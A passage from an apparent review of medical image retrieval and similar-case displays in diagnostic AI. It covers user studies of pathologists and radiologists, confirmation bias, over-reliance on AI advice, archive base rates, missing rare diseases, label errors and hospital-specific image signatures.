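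The tools made no detectable difference to diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) or to the pathologists' confidence in their diagnoses (p = 0.7). But each interface had only 36 readings, so the study could easily have missed a 15-percentage-point difference in accuracy. Accuracy is also hard to score when experts disagree about an image's diagnosis. Cai and colleagues accept that only a full clinical trial could detect subtle differences.

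The ratings for SMILY are probably somewhat too high, because its developers ran the study and users could see which system had the new controls despite the names "Version A" and "Version B". SMILY also let users restrict the results to certain diagnoses, see more varied examples of each, and view all the results on a graph, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the three main tools.

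### Testing a diagnosis by changing the search

The pathologists used all three tools and often switched between them during a case. Many started with a crop and then made finer adjustments with examples or sliders. Choosing examples felt natural but took a median of 86 seconds per round, compared with 15 seconds for a slider. They chose only about two examples each time, and sometimes couldn't tell whether the results were improving. One pathologist noticed that his examples all contained a lot of connective tissue, as the original image did, so the search kept returning more of it until he corrected this with a slider.

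Some pathologists treated each refinement of the search as a test of their suspected diagnosis. They felt reassured when each round returned more similar cases with that diagnosis, and wondered whether they were wrong when other diagnoses appeared. One compared refining the search to looking at an object from several sides.

A pathologist could also use the sliders to view images ranging from separate to heavily fused glands, each with its diagnosis, and judge where her own case belonged. This suits borderline cancers because the change from grade 3 to grade 4 is gradual. The sliders' names could also remind her of a feature she had forgotten to consider. One participant felt the tools had made him think "maybe too much", and a busy pathologist could easily spend too long on an unlikely disease.

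The clinicians interviewed for *Designing for Complementarity* (2024), a study of decision support in diagnostic imaging, repeatedly said that they too use counterfactual reasoning, asking what would have to be different for another conclusion to hold. They welcomed the idea of software offering both counterfactual explanations and similar cases. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (Plass, Kargl and colleagues, 2023), a review of explainable AI for pathologists, likewise calls for interfaces that let experts ask "what if" questions. A concept slider comes close to this by showing real, diagnosed cases that resemble the patient's tissue with one feature changed.

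Not every expert wants to deal with concepts, though. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, five experienced gastroenterologists gave their opinions on several displays, including one that used concept directions to calculate how much each concept had influenced a classifier. Three liked that display and two didn't, and several said the information should be as simple as possible. But the display only showed fixed scores, and a slider that immediately brings up new images may be easier to understand.

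### The software's mistake or the pathologist's

Unexpected results made the pathologists wonder what the software was responding to. One guessed that it had picked up single cell nuclei, and another guessed that a large benign gland in a corner of the image was dominating the search. They could test a guess like this by cutting out the gland and searching again. *CheXtriev* automates this kind of test for chest X-rays.

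These tests mattered most when the results contradicted the pathologist's diagnosis. One participant's search kept returning cases of prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, abnormal cells that can precede cancer. The participant couldn't see why and said, "Now I'm questioning myself." Ignoring the results would be right if the software had matched something irrelevant, but a serious mistake if the pathologist had overlooked something important.

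Suppose a search returns cases with an unexpected diagnosis, and the pathologist suspects that a benign gland in her image is misleading it. She can crop out the gland and search again. If the diagnosis disappears from the results, the gland was probably responsible, and she can disregard the earlier results if she is sure the gland is benign. If the diagnosis still appears, she has good reason to re-examine the rest of the tissue.

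The test can mislead her whether the warning disappears or persists. If the gland she removed was the lesion she had misread, removing it would also make the warning disappear, and she would blame the software for her own mistake. If the warning persists, the cause may be another irrelevant feature that she hasn't thought of. Cropping also removes the surrounding tissue and changes the size of the images being compared, so the results could change for reasons unrelated to the gland. The test shows which part of the image affected the results, but the pathologist still has to decide whether that part matters medically.

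Some participants began to crop out troublesome areas before their first search. This saves time if the areas are irrelevant, but it also prevents the search from drawing attention to them. Cai and colleagues describe all this behaviour from recordings and interviews, but they do not report how often the pathologists correctly worked out whether a mistake was their own or the algorithm's. The study therefore shows that experts use the tools to try to do this, but not how well they succeed.

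### Searching for confirmation

The most obvious danger of refining a search is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. A pathologist who suspects grade 4 may raise the slider for fused glands, see more grade 4 cancers, and feel more certain. But fused glands are typical of grade 4, so raising the slider would return more grade 4 cases for almost any query. In the worked example above, moving the slider half a step replaced the grade 3 case at the top of the list with a grade 4 case. One participant worried about putting too much of his own interpretation into the search and then getting it back as a result.

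The sliders are safer for finding images to compare than for counting diagnoses. If the pathologist looks closely at the grade 4 cases and finds that their glands are much more fused than her patient's, the difference is evidence against her suspicion. But if she only notes that most of the results are now grade 4, she has learned almost nothing about the patient. Restricting the results to the diagnoses she is considering carries a similar risk, because it hides any unexpected ones.

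Cai and colleagues saw no sign that SMILY made diagnoses worse, but their study wasn't designed to detect confirmation bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) was designed to detect it, although it used software that gives a number instead of similar cases. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates with an AI model's prediction beside each image.

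The researchers selected cases in which the final answer was still wrong and calculated how much the expert's first estimate and the software's prediction had each contributed to it. When the two differed by more than 15 percentage points, they had about equal weight (0.47 for the estimate and 0.43 for the prediction). When they were closer together and wrong in the same direction, the prediction's weight rose to 0.60 and the estimate's fell to 0.25. Average confidence was also higher in these cases, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 3.24.

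The confidence result is easier to interpret than the weights, because it is hard to tell statistically which of two nearly equal numbers influenced an answer. The researchers also kept only wrong final answers, which excluded every case in which an expert resisted a bad prediction and got the answer right. It is usually reasonable to feel more confident when a second opinion agrees, but the experts couldn't tell when the agreement was a coincidence of two errors.

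The experts worked against a ten-second countdown in half of the cases. The link between agreeing with the software and following it was slightly weaker in these cases, although Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to strengthen the bias. The experts also moved closer to the software's predictions overall. The researchers suggest that people in a hurry may accept advice whether or not it fits their first opinion.

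The experts in Rosbach's study couldn't alter the prediction, but a pathologist using SMILY can keep adjusting the search until the results support her view, which could make false confirmation more likely. She can also inspect the retrieved cases, though, and may find that they don't look like her patient's tissue.

### Ways to reduce the bias

Cai and colleagues suggest two additions to the software. It could point out refinements the user hasn't tried, such as lowering a slider that she has only raised. It could also alert her when a refinement brings up more cases of a diagnosis she isn't considering. The alert seems especially useful, because a pathologist counting grade 4 cases may not notice that a third diagnosis has started to appear.

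Rosbach's team recommends teaching doctors about cognitive biases and designing software that makes them stop and reason before they accept an answer. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) presented ophthalmologists with a detailed design of this kind for reading retinal photographs. The doctor first records an assessment without seeing the software's. If the doctor has found disease, they must write down their reasons before the software shows its result. If only the software has found disease, it highlights the suspicious area to prompt the doctor to consider the opposite conclusion.

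In a similar procedure for image retrieval, the pathologist would record her diagnosis and the features supporting it before searching. The software could then start with the most similar cases that had a different diagnosis. If she changed her mind, the record would also make it harder for her to believe that she had suspected the new diagnosis all along. But the extra steps would take time. Cai and colleagues left their own suggestions to future work, so their study provides no evidence that these would improve diagnosis.

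### More trust or better-placed trust

Pathologists trusted SMILY more when they could refine the search, and the largest increase was in how benevolent they considered it. Cai and colleagues think this may be because the software adapted to the pathologists' interests. Greater trust makes people more willing to use a tool without making the tool more reliable. The study didn't measure whether pathologists relied on the search more when it was right and less when it was wrong, so we don't know whether their trust was better placed. Cai's team also warns that people may believe their adjustments are improving the results when they aren't.

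*How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images* (Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins, 2018) compared confidence in right and wrong answers among 16 graduate students without medical expertise. After a ten-minute introduction to four kinds of skin lesion, the students classified 20 images without help and 20 with the 15 most similar archive images beside each one. The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions, so practice during the session shouldn't have favoured either one.

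The students' accuracy rose from 51.6% to 60.9%. They recognised more ordinary moles (up from 50 to 72 of 80) and more melanomas (up from 37 to 49), but fewer seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths (down from 29 to 19). This drop was not statistically significant. Sadeghi and colleagues suspect that the archive held too few keratoses, so the search returned mostly other lesions.

The students' confidence rose from 71.6% to 78.2% of the maximum for correct answers and from 67.2% to 69.7% for wrong ones. The gap grew from about four points to more than eight, which suggests that the similar images helped the students a little in telling when they were right, though they were still nearly 70% confident when they were wrong. The 11 students' trust in the new tool didn't differ significantly from their trust in the results of their own earlier medical image searches (p = 0.65), but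 this comparison is little evidence of how much they trusted either. In a master's thesis from the same project, SadeghiSheikhTabaghi (2018) reports that 34 non-medical users also became more accurate and more confident.

These users had no refinement tools and little knowledge to question a result. A pathologist can suspect that a benign gland is misleading the search because she knows what one looks like, but a beginner may not be able to. *User Tests for Assessing a Medical Image Retrieval System* (Markonis, Baroz and colleagues, 2013) describes an early trial of Khresmoi in which the five users often complained about irrelevant images near the top of the list. One medical student explained that students need extremely relevant results because they lack the knowledge to exclude bad images on their own.

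## Do similar cases help experts accept correct AI advice and reject wrong advice?

Pathologists using SMILY searched for cases and drew their own conclusions. Much diagnostic software instead provides a diagnosis, and its developers can add a similar case to justify it. The software might classify a lung nodule as malignant and show an earlier malignant nodule that looks like it. Ideally, showing the similar case would reduce both under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) and over-reliance (accepting wrong advice). A justification that only makes the software more persuasive reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

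Wrong advice is persuasive even without a justification. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly, respectively.

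### A typical example or a marked region

A team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University compared two ways of justifying AI advice on chest X-rays (*Radiology*, November 2024). The participants were 132 radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine, and about three quarters of them were residents. Each physician read eight X-rays, each with a short patient history. After opening an X-ray, they saw advice from a simulated AI tool and could accept, edit or reject it. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two, chosen at random for each physician.

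The researchers also randomly assigned each physician to one of two displays. One showed a box around the region that supported the suggested diagnosis. The other showed a typical X-ray of that diagnosis beside the patient's, with a note that the tool had found the two similar.

| Display | Correct diagnoses with correct advice | Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | Accuracy with six correct and two wrong suggestions |
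|---|---|---|---|
| Marked region | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 75.5% |
| Typical example | 617 of 723 (85.3%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) | 70.5% |

The last column averages the two accuracies, weighted by the study's mix of advice. The result is 75.5 for the marked region (0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6) and 70.5 for the example (0.75 × 85.3 + 0.25 × 26.1).

Accuracy was slightly higher with examples when the advice was wrong, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Even if the difference is real, it is too small to matter, because at these rates examples would give higher overall accuracy only if more than three quarters of the advice were wrong.

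Two X-rays account for much of the gap between boxes and examples when the advice was correct. One showed a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with the box and 46% with the example. The other showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach moves up into the chest, and 97% diagnosed it correctly with the box and 80% with the example. On the remaining six X-rays, accuracy was 96.6% with boxes and 92.9% with examples. A box shows the doctor where the rib is broken, while an X-ray of another patient shows only what a broken rib looks like. Retrieved cases may have the same weakness with any small finding, unless the software also marks the matching regions.

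Physicians spent about 19 seconds on the advice when it came with a box and 23 when it came with an example. The researchers combined speed and agreement in a measure called "simple trust", which divides the percentage by which the final diagnosis agrees with the advice, or departs from it, by the number of seconds the physician spent considering it. Roughly, a physician who agrees completely after 10 seconds scores 10, one who agrees completely after 40 seconds scores 2.5, and one who rejects the advice completely after 10 seconds scores −10.

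Physicians showed more simple trust, meaning quick agreement with the advice, when they saw boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification and warn that boxes could encourage over-reliance. But when the advice was wrong, physicians gave wrong answers about as often with examples as with boxes, so the result doesn't clearly favour examples. Quick agreement can also mean that the box made the advice easy to check. The physicians seemed unaware of any influence, as neither their confidence nor their ratings of the advice's usefulness differed significantly between the displays.

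The experiment is only indirect evidence about image retrieval. Three radiologists prepared the examples by hand to fit the suggested diagnosis, instead of software retrieving them from an archive. Each physician also saw only one example per X-ray. A search might have returned several cases with conflicting diagnoses, which could have raised doubts about wrong advice. Every group saw the advice with some justification, so the study can't show whether the examples were better or worse than no justification.

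### Examples from the model itself

In other experiments, the examples came from the model that made the prediction. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), Gallée, Lisson and colleagues asked six radiologists in Ulm to judge whether 36 lung nodules were malignant. For 12 nodules, the radiologists saw only the model's prediction. For another 12, they also saw its scores for features such as roundness and sharpness of the margin. For the last 12, they saw the scores and a typical image for each feature. The model's prediction was wrong for half of the nodules in each group.

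When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with both scores and images. When it was wrong, they were least accurate with both, while scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as the model gave more explanation. The images seem to have made the model more convincing whether or not it was right. But each display had only six wrong predictions, all for different nodules, so a few misleading nodules could have produced this pattern. The radiologists also saw only one slice of each scan, which may have made them less confident and easier to sway.

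Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images of its head. The clinicians assessed 65 images three times, with at least a day between rounds. They worked alone in the first round, saw an AI model's estimate in the second, and also saw its explanation in the third. The explanation highlighted parts of the ultrasound image and showed similar parts of training images.

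The clinicians' average error in judging a fetus's age was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 with the model's estimate, and 14.3 with the estimate and explanation. The improvement from the estimate was statistically significant, but the additional 1.4 days from the explanation was not (p = 0.6). The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates. However, they normally work out age by measuring the fetus, and had no training in judging it by eye.

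The explanation helped six clinicians and hurt four, with changes in error ranging from a 7.1-day decrease to a 4.6-day increase. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This second clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Others complained that the matched images showed a different part of the head or looked nothing like the fetus being assessed. An unconvincing example can therefore lead clinicians to rely too little on a model that is usually right.

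Age, experience and prior opinion of AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve (correlation −0.74 between perceived helpfulness and the change in error), but a hospital would learn who found them helpful only after the clinicians had tried the tool.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether the clinicians relied on the model when they should have. They counted a clinician as relying on the model if the clinician's new estimate was closer to the model's than the first estimate was. They considered this reliance appropriate if the model's estimate was more accurate than the clinician's first estimate, and over-reliance if it was less accurate. If the model's estimate was more accurate but the clinician didn't move closer to it, they counted that as under-reliance.

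Suppose a fetus is 210 days old, a sonographer estimates 200, and the model estimates 222. If she changes her answer to 208, this counts as over-reliance because the model's error of 12 days was larger than her original error of 10, even though her error has fallen to two days. The measure reflects whether she was right to trust the model, regardless of whether her answer improved. By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without the explanation and 69.2% with it, not a significant difference (p = 0.3). With the explanation, under-reliance was more common than over-reliance.

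Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, report a much larger gain with a model that bases its predictions on similar earlier brain-wave recordings. Eight clinical staff, none of them experts in reading these recordings, classified 100 of them with and without the system, two weeks apart. Half had its help in the first round and half in the second. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 71% with the system. But the study compared the system with no AI, so the prediction alone might have produced most of the gain, as it did for the sonographers.

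### When persuasion pays

A justification can make physicians more likely to accept AI advice, whether the advice is correct or wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, who answered questions alone and then with written advice from a language model. When their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they adopted the advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When their first answer was correct and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

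Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on who is right more often. Let a be the number of cases in which only the advice is right and b the number in which only the physician is right. If physicians adopt correct advice in a share A of the first group and keep their own answer in a share K of the second, the net gain in correct answers is

gain = A × a − (1 − K) × b

If the advice could correct *a* wrong answers and turn *b* correct answers wrong, physicians would gain 0.34*a* − 0.08*b* correct answers without citations and 0.77*a* − 0.65*b* with them. Citations therefore give the larger gain only if *a* is more than about 1.3 times *b*. With *a* = 40 and *b* = 10, physicians would gain about 24 correct answers with citations and 13 without. With *a* and *b* both 10, they would gain about one with citations and three without.

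If a similar case only makes users more likely to accept advice, right or wrong, it would therefore help a novice with good software more than an expert who is as accurate as the software. The figures may not apply to images. The study also compared advice that had a citation with advice that didn't, so the two sets of questions may have differed in other ways.

In another experiment with written explanations, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with an explanation and 69.9% without one. There was no evidence that the effect of explanations differed between correct and wrong advice, so they may have made people more willing to follow advice without helping them judge it.

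### Why a retrieved case could expose a mistake

Suppose the software calls a nodule malignant and shows a radiologist the three most similar nodules in the archive, all malignant. These cases can help her catch a wrong prediction if four things are true:

1. The archive's reference diagnoses are correct.
2. The retrieved nodules differ visibly from the patient's nodule more often when the prediction is wrong than when it is right.
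3. The radiologist notices the difference and can tell that it matters.
4. She then gives the prediction less weight.

A hospital can do much to ensure that the diagnoses are correct, for example by including only cases with a biopsy, but it has less control over what radiologists notice. Cabitza (2024) points out that developers commonly assume all users see the same cases as similar, but seldom test this. The seven pathologists in Shang's study barely agreed on which search results were good, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

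Some experts, including sonographers in Nicolson's study, give a prediction less weight when the examples look wrong. But one sonographer became less accurate by doing this, because the model was usually better than she was. A visible mismatch is useful only if the prediction then tends to be wrong, which is doubtful given how most systems find their examples.

### The same network finds the cases

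The classifier and the image search often use the same neural network. In Tschandl's 2018 system, both started from the same 2,048 numbers, called an embedding, that the network produced for each image. Suppose a patient has a harmless inflammation with a spiky edge, and the network gives it an embedding close to those of spiky cancers. The classifier then labels it cancer, and the search returns cancers. These cases appear to confirm the prediction, but they were chosen using the same misleading embedding.

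Probability theory shows how little such a confirmation is worth. Suppose half of all nodules are malignant and the classifier is right about 80% of malignant and 80% of benign ones. If it predicts cancer, the odds of cancer are 4 to 1, or 80%. If the search then returns mostly malignant cases, this result, R, multiplies the odds by

P(R | malignant, predicted malignant) / P(R | benign, predicted malignant)

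If the search is also right 80% of the time but makes its errors independently of the classifier, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. This raises the odds that the classifier is correct from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the search always agrees with the classifier, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. Suppose instead that the search returns mostly malignant cases for 95% of correct cancer predictions and 70% of wrong ones. The ratio is then 1.36 and the probability 84%. A radiologist who treated these cases as an independent second opinion would be too confident, putting the probability at 94% instead of 84%.

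Some designs make the examples almost certain to agree with the AI's prediction. The models built by Barnett and colleagues and by Nicolson's team calculate a prediction from the patient's similarity to stored examples. The examples therefore accurately show how the model reached its answer, unlike many explanations added afterwards, but they aren't independent evidence that the answer is right. The cases shown by ASSERT and CLEAR-WSI aren't independent evidence either, because both systems show only cases of the predicted disease.

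### Can an expert see a poor match?

The calculation above uses only the diagnoses of the retrieved cases. A radiologist can also look at the images, and her judgement doesn't depend on the network's embedding. She may notice that the retrieved cancers are solid while her patient's nodule is hazy. If the archive has no cases of the patient's disease, even the nearest case may look obviously different.

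This defence is weakest when one disease closely resembles another. A search selects the images most similar to the patient's, so any it selects from the wrong disease will be the most misleading examples of that disease. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people accepted or rejected a computer's identification of a bird. When they saw the most similar photographs of the species it had named, they accepted 81.5% of its wrong answers. Most people know less about birds than radiologists know about lungs, but radiologists also face diseases they have rarely seen. *Cases Are King*, a user study of case-based explanations, also found that the similarity of the earlier case affected how convincing people found it and how much they trusted the system.

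A second network could make the search less likely to repeat the classifier's mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate whether two photographs show the same class, then used its estimates to adjust a classifier's predictions. In one test with 196 types of car, the classifier alone was right 86.2% of the time. Ranking its leading candidates by the second network's estimates alone gave 85.7%, but combining the two gave 88.3%, which suggests that they made partly different errors.

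The second network started from the classifier's own image features and learned from pairs the classifier had helped select, so the two networks weren't fully independent. Even separately built medical networks could share errors if they learned from the same mislabelled scans. A hospital would have to measure how often the retrieved cases support a wrong prediction, even with a second network.

### Showing the rival diagnoses

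Another solution is to show cases of competing diagnoses, as the pathologists in Cai's study wanted. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 60 people who judged whether bird identifications were correct. Some saw five photographs of the predicted species, while others saw one photograph of each of the five most likely species. Accuracy was 54.6% with the predicted species alone, barely better than guessing, and 64.6% with all five. People who saw all five species could see when another bird matched better.

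Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, tried a related approach with doctors and real retrieved cases, but without an AI prediction. Sixteen orthopaedists recorded whether each of 18 spinal X-rays showed a fracture. The software then showed them the two most similar X-rays with the same answer and the most similar one with the opposite answer, and they could change their minds.

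The doctors' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.53). They corrected 11 of their 61 initial errors and abandoned five of their 227 correct answers. A test that pairs each doctor's two answers for the same X-ray suits this design better, but its p-value is still about 0.2. Six of the ten specialists improved, but none of the six residents did, although the residents rated the cases as more useful than the specialists did. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the residents may have fixated on their first answers.

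In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed AI explanations. They concluded that examples had the most consistently positive results and showed promise against over-reliance. But only six of the studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by measuring how often clinicians accepted wrong predictions. Of these six, two had positive results, two negative, one mixed and one neutral.

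Both positive studies came from Cabitza's group. One was the spine experiment. Ud Din and colleagues describe its gain in accuracy as significant, but the spine paper's own test found that it wasn't. The doctors in that experiment also saw no AI prediction, so it can't show whether similar cases help people reject a wrong one. The other example-based methods in the review mostly use artificially altered images and typical examples learned by a model, not cases retrieved from an archive.

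To test this directly, researchers could ask radiologists to record a diagnosis for each scan, then show them a classifier's prediction with or without retrieved cases. The cases could be retrieved by the classifier's own network or by a separately trained one, and could show only the predicted disease or also the most likely alternatives. Researchers could then count how often radiologists adopt correct advice after an initial error and how often they keep a correct diagnosis when the advice is wrong.

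When radiologists record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can count how often they accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Recording a diagnosis first may also stop radiologists from accepting advice without thinking, but it could strengthen confirmation bias by making them reluctant to change their first answer. To find out which effect is larger, the researchers would need to compare these radiologists' final accuracy with that of a group that sees the advice from the start.

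The wrong predictions in such a test should be the network's real mistakes, because a search is more likely to retrieve cases that support them. If researchers instead attach a random wrong diagnosis to a scan, as Tschandl's team did when it altered the network's percentages, an ordinary search will often still retrieve cases of the correct disease, and radiologists will easily see the contradiction.

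## When do retrieved cases mislead?

A radiologist can notice that a retrieved nodule looks unlike her patient's, but the screen doesn't show her how many cancers the archive holds, which diseases it lacks, or whether two scans look alike only because they came from the same scanner. Any of these can mislead even an expert who compares the images carefully.

### A share of matches is not a risk

Suppose a dermatologist searches with an image of her patient's lesion, and 10% of malignant lesions and 5% of benign ones resemble it. The archive holds 500 of each. The search finds 50 malignant and 25 benign matches, so 67% of the matches are malignant.

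Her clinic, however, sees only 50 malignant lesions for every 950 benign ones. Among 1,000 such patients, 5 malignant and 47.5 benign lesions would resemble the query, so her patient's risk is about 10%. The general rule is

odds that a match is malignant = (m / b) × (M / B)

Here m and b are the shares of malignant and benign lesions that resemble the query, and M and B are the numbers of malignant and benign lesions in the collection. Since m/b is 2, resemblance to the query doubles the odds of malignancy in both the archive and the clinic. But those odds start at 1 to 1 in the archive and 1 to 19 in the clinic.

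Public archives differ widely in their mix of diseases. The table shows the same query applied to three skin collections, using counts from *DermDiff* (2025), a paper on reducing racial bias in skin diagnosis.

| Collection | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant | Share of matches malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), 2016–2020 | 5,090 | 52,874 | 9% | 16% |
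| DDI | 171 | 485 | 26% | 41% |
| Fitzpatrick17k, tumours only | 2,263 | 2,234 | 50% | 67% |

Chest X-ray collections vary just as much. According to *MEDFAIR* (2022), a comparison of fairness methods for medical imaging, about 90% of the images in the public CheXpert collection are labeled "unhealthy", against about 60% in MIMIC-CXR. If X-rays like the one being searched are twice as common among unhealthy patients as among healthy ones, about 95% of the matches from CheXpert would be unhealthy, against 75% from MIMIC-CXR.

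Software could correct the count by weighting each match by how common its diagnosis is in the clinic compared with the archive. In the example, a malignant match would count 0.1 (5% divided by 50%) and a benign one 1.9, which gives the right answer of about 10%. The correction works for 75 matches but not for a short list. The corrected risk would be 7% with three malignant cases among the top five, 17% with four, and 100% with five.

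The clinic's average rate of disease is also wrong for many patients. In HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 skin images, *MEDFAIR* counts 0.4% of images from patients under 20 as unhealthy, compared with 32% of images from patients aged 80 or over. A search that uses only the image doesn't account for this difference.

A simpler remedy is to display how many cases of each diagnosis the archive holds, so that doctors can see that four cancers among five results mean little when most of the archive is cancer. Endo's residents, who got worse at recognising benign nodules, were searching an archive that was 86% malignant. Grouping the results by diagnosis removes the misleading count, but the evidence for it is mixed. The radiologists in Berlin improved by ten percentage points with a tool that ranked diseases, but showing equal numbers of images for each diagnosis produced little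 gain for breast masses and none for skin lesions. None of these experiments tested whether grouping helped readers judge more accurately how likely a disease was.

### Diseases with few cases or none

If the archive has no cases of a disease, the search returns the most similar cases of other conditions, each labeled with a definite diagnosis. This is most likely with rare diseases, where doctors most want help.

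Archives of rare diseases such as salivary gland cancer fill slowly. Roesel and colleagues cite a rate of 5.2 cases per million people a year in Germany, and the World Health Organization recognises 21 malignant types. A hospital serving a million people would see about five cases a year and could wait many years for some types. In the team's archive of 137 cases, five of the 12 categories accounted for 82%.

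A few cases can be enough if the tumour looks distinctive. With two cases each of melanoma and carcinoid tumour, all four models ranked the matching case first, which a random choice would do less than 1% of the time. None did so for basal cell adenocarcinoma. Having more cases didn't guarantee success. Only four of the seven categories with at least five cases had above-chance results from every model, whether the team counted the first result or the top three.

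These figures describe only diseases that are already in the archive. Roesel's team excluded tumours with a single case because each query needed a match among the other cases. In a hospital, the first case of a disease has no match in the archive, so every diagnosis on the retrieved list is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested PathSearch on rare cancers in a different way. They used slides from five disease groups to search a collection that also contained normal tissue and other tumours from the same organs as distractors. The test used 1,198 slides from two hospitals. PathSearch ranked a slide from the right group first 97.5% of the time, but the best competing system reached 96.5%, so the task can't have been very hard. The test shows that software can find a rare cancer among many distractors, but not how it behaves when the collection has no examples of that cancer.

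Tschandl's 2018 experiment comes closer to that situation, because the search beat a classifier only when the archive contained the diagnoses the network had never learned. The most direct remedy is therefore to add cases to the archive, if necessary from other hospitals, where privacy rules allow it.

### Declining to answer

A search tool could also set a minimum similarity and either hide cases below it or show them with a warning, so that users know when it has found no close match.

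Roesel's results suggest that hiding matches with low similarity scores would work only moderately well, because the scores of correct and incorrect matches overlapped (AUC 0.754 for the best model). If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that hid 80% of the incorrect matches would also hide about 45% of the correct ones. When a pathologist is diagnosing a rare tumour, the threshold could hide the only helpful case.

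The threshold would also have to be set separately for each model, because a high similarity score may reflect the model more than the quality of the match. Atlas2-S, the smallest model, gave the highest average score (1.49, against 1.34 for Atlas2) but was the worst at separating correct from incorrect matches.

Roesel's team measured this overlap only for tumours with a correct match in the archive. Researchers could test the more important case, a disease missing from the archive, by removing every example of it, searching with an image from a patient who has it, and counting how often the software declines to return a match. A low score might expose a missing disease that looks unusual, but if the disease closely resembles a common one, the score will be high and the software will probably show the wrong disease without a warning.

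### Wrong, disputed and outdated diagnoses

An expert usually has to trust the label on a retrieved case. If 8.3% of an archive's labels were doubtful, as in the Dutch series of salivary gland tumours, and the doubtful ones were scattered at random, 35% of top-5 lists would contain at least one.

One wrong label among five retrieved cases may do little harm, because the other four can outweigh it. A consistent mistake is more dangerous. If a hospital has always confused one tumour with another, most of the retrieved cases may carry the same wrong diagnosis, and a classifier trained on that archive would probably make the same mistake.

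Some labels were reasonable when a pathologist wrote them but are now out of date. Roesel's archive built up over several years, and its diagnoses don't follow the latest edition of the international tumour classification. Genetic findings continue to split old categories into new ones, and pathologists can't reliably separate some tumours by appearance alone. A search may therefore find the right tumour under an outdated name.

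For other diagnoses, experts disagree on the right answer. Without the search, Wang's four pathologists all gave the same grade to only 20% of the liver cancers. An archive that stores one pathologist's grade for such a tumour presents an opinion as a fact. Storing several pathologists' grades would be more honest because it would show the disagreement.

Spada and colleagues want diagnoses that a test can settle to be confirmed by tissue examination or another accepted standard. A search tool could at least show how doctors reached each diagnosis, so that users can discount any that rests on a single reading. But admitting only biopsied cases would distort the mix of diseases in the archive. Doctors mostly biopsy lesions that worry them, so the archive would lose many of the harmless lesions that clinics see every day, and the remaining benign cases would look unusually suspicious.

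A hospital could also use the search to check its own archive. If a case's nearest neighbours nearly all have a different diagnosis, a pathologist could review the case. That would catch isolated errors, but not a mistake the hospital has made consistently.

### Matching the hospital instead of the disease

Laboratories use different stains, leave them on for different times, and scan the slides with different machines. A pathologist learns to ignore the resulting differences in colour and sharpness, but a neural network's measure of similarity may include them.

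In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify which hospital had supplied a slide to The Cancer Genome Atlas, the public collection that many search developers use. Its AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer. A model given only clinical details, such as the patients' age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623. Differences between the hospitals' patients therefore explain little of the network's accuracy, which probably comes mostly from how the hospitals prepared and scanned the tissue.

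A network can pick up these signatures without being trained to. In *Biased data, biased AI*, Dehkharghanian, Asilian Bidgoli and colleagues (2023) trained a small program to identify the hospital from two existing networks' embeddings. Among the 24 largest contributing hospitals, it was right 70% of the time with a network trained on everyday photographs and 86% with one trained to classify cancers.

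The team then tested the effect on image search, using Yottixel's method of comparing slides. Ten of the 40 prostate cancer slides came from the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers searched with each of these ten and took the five nearest slides. They expected about ten of the 50 results to come from Pittsburgh, but 43 did. All the slides had the same cancer, so none of the results had the wrong diagnosis, but the search was plainly not choosing the slides with the most similar tumours.

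The bias can also make a search look better than it is. Of the 141 institutions that contributed to the collection, 57 supplied only one type of cancer. A search that matched slides only by institution would still return the right cancer for slides from those 57.

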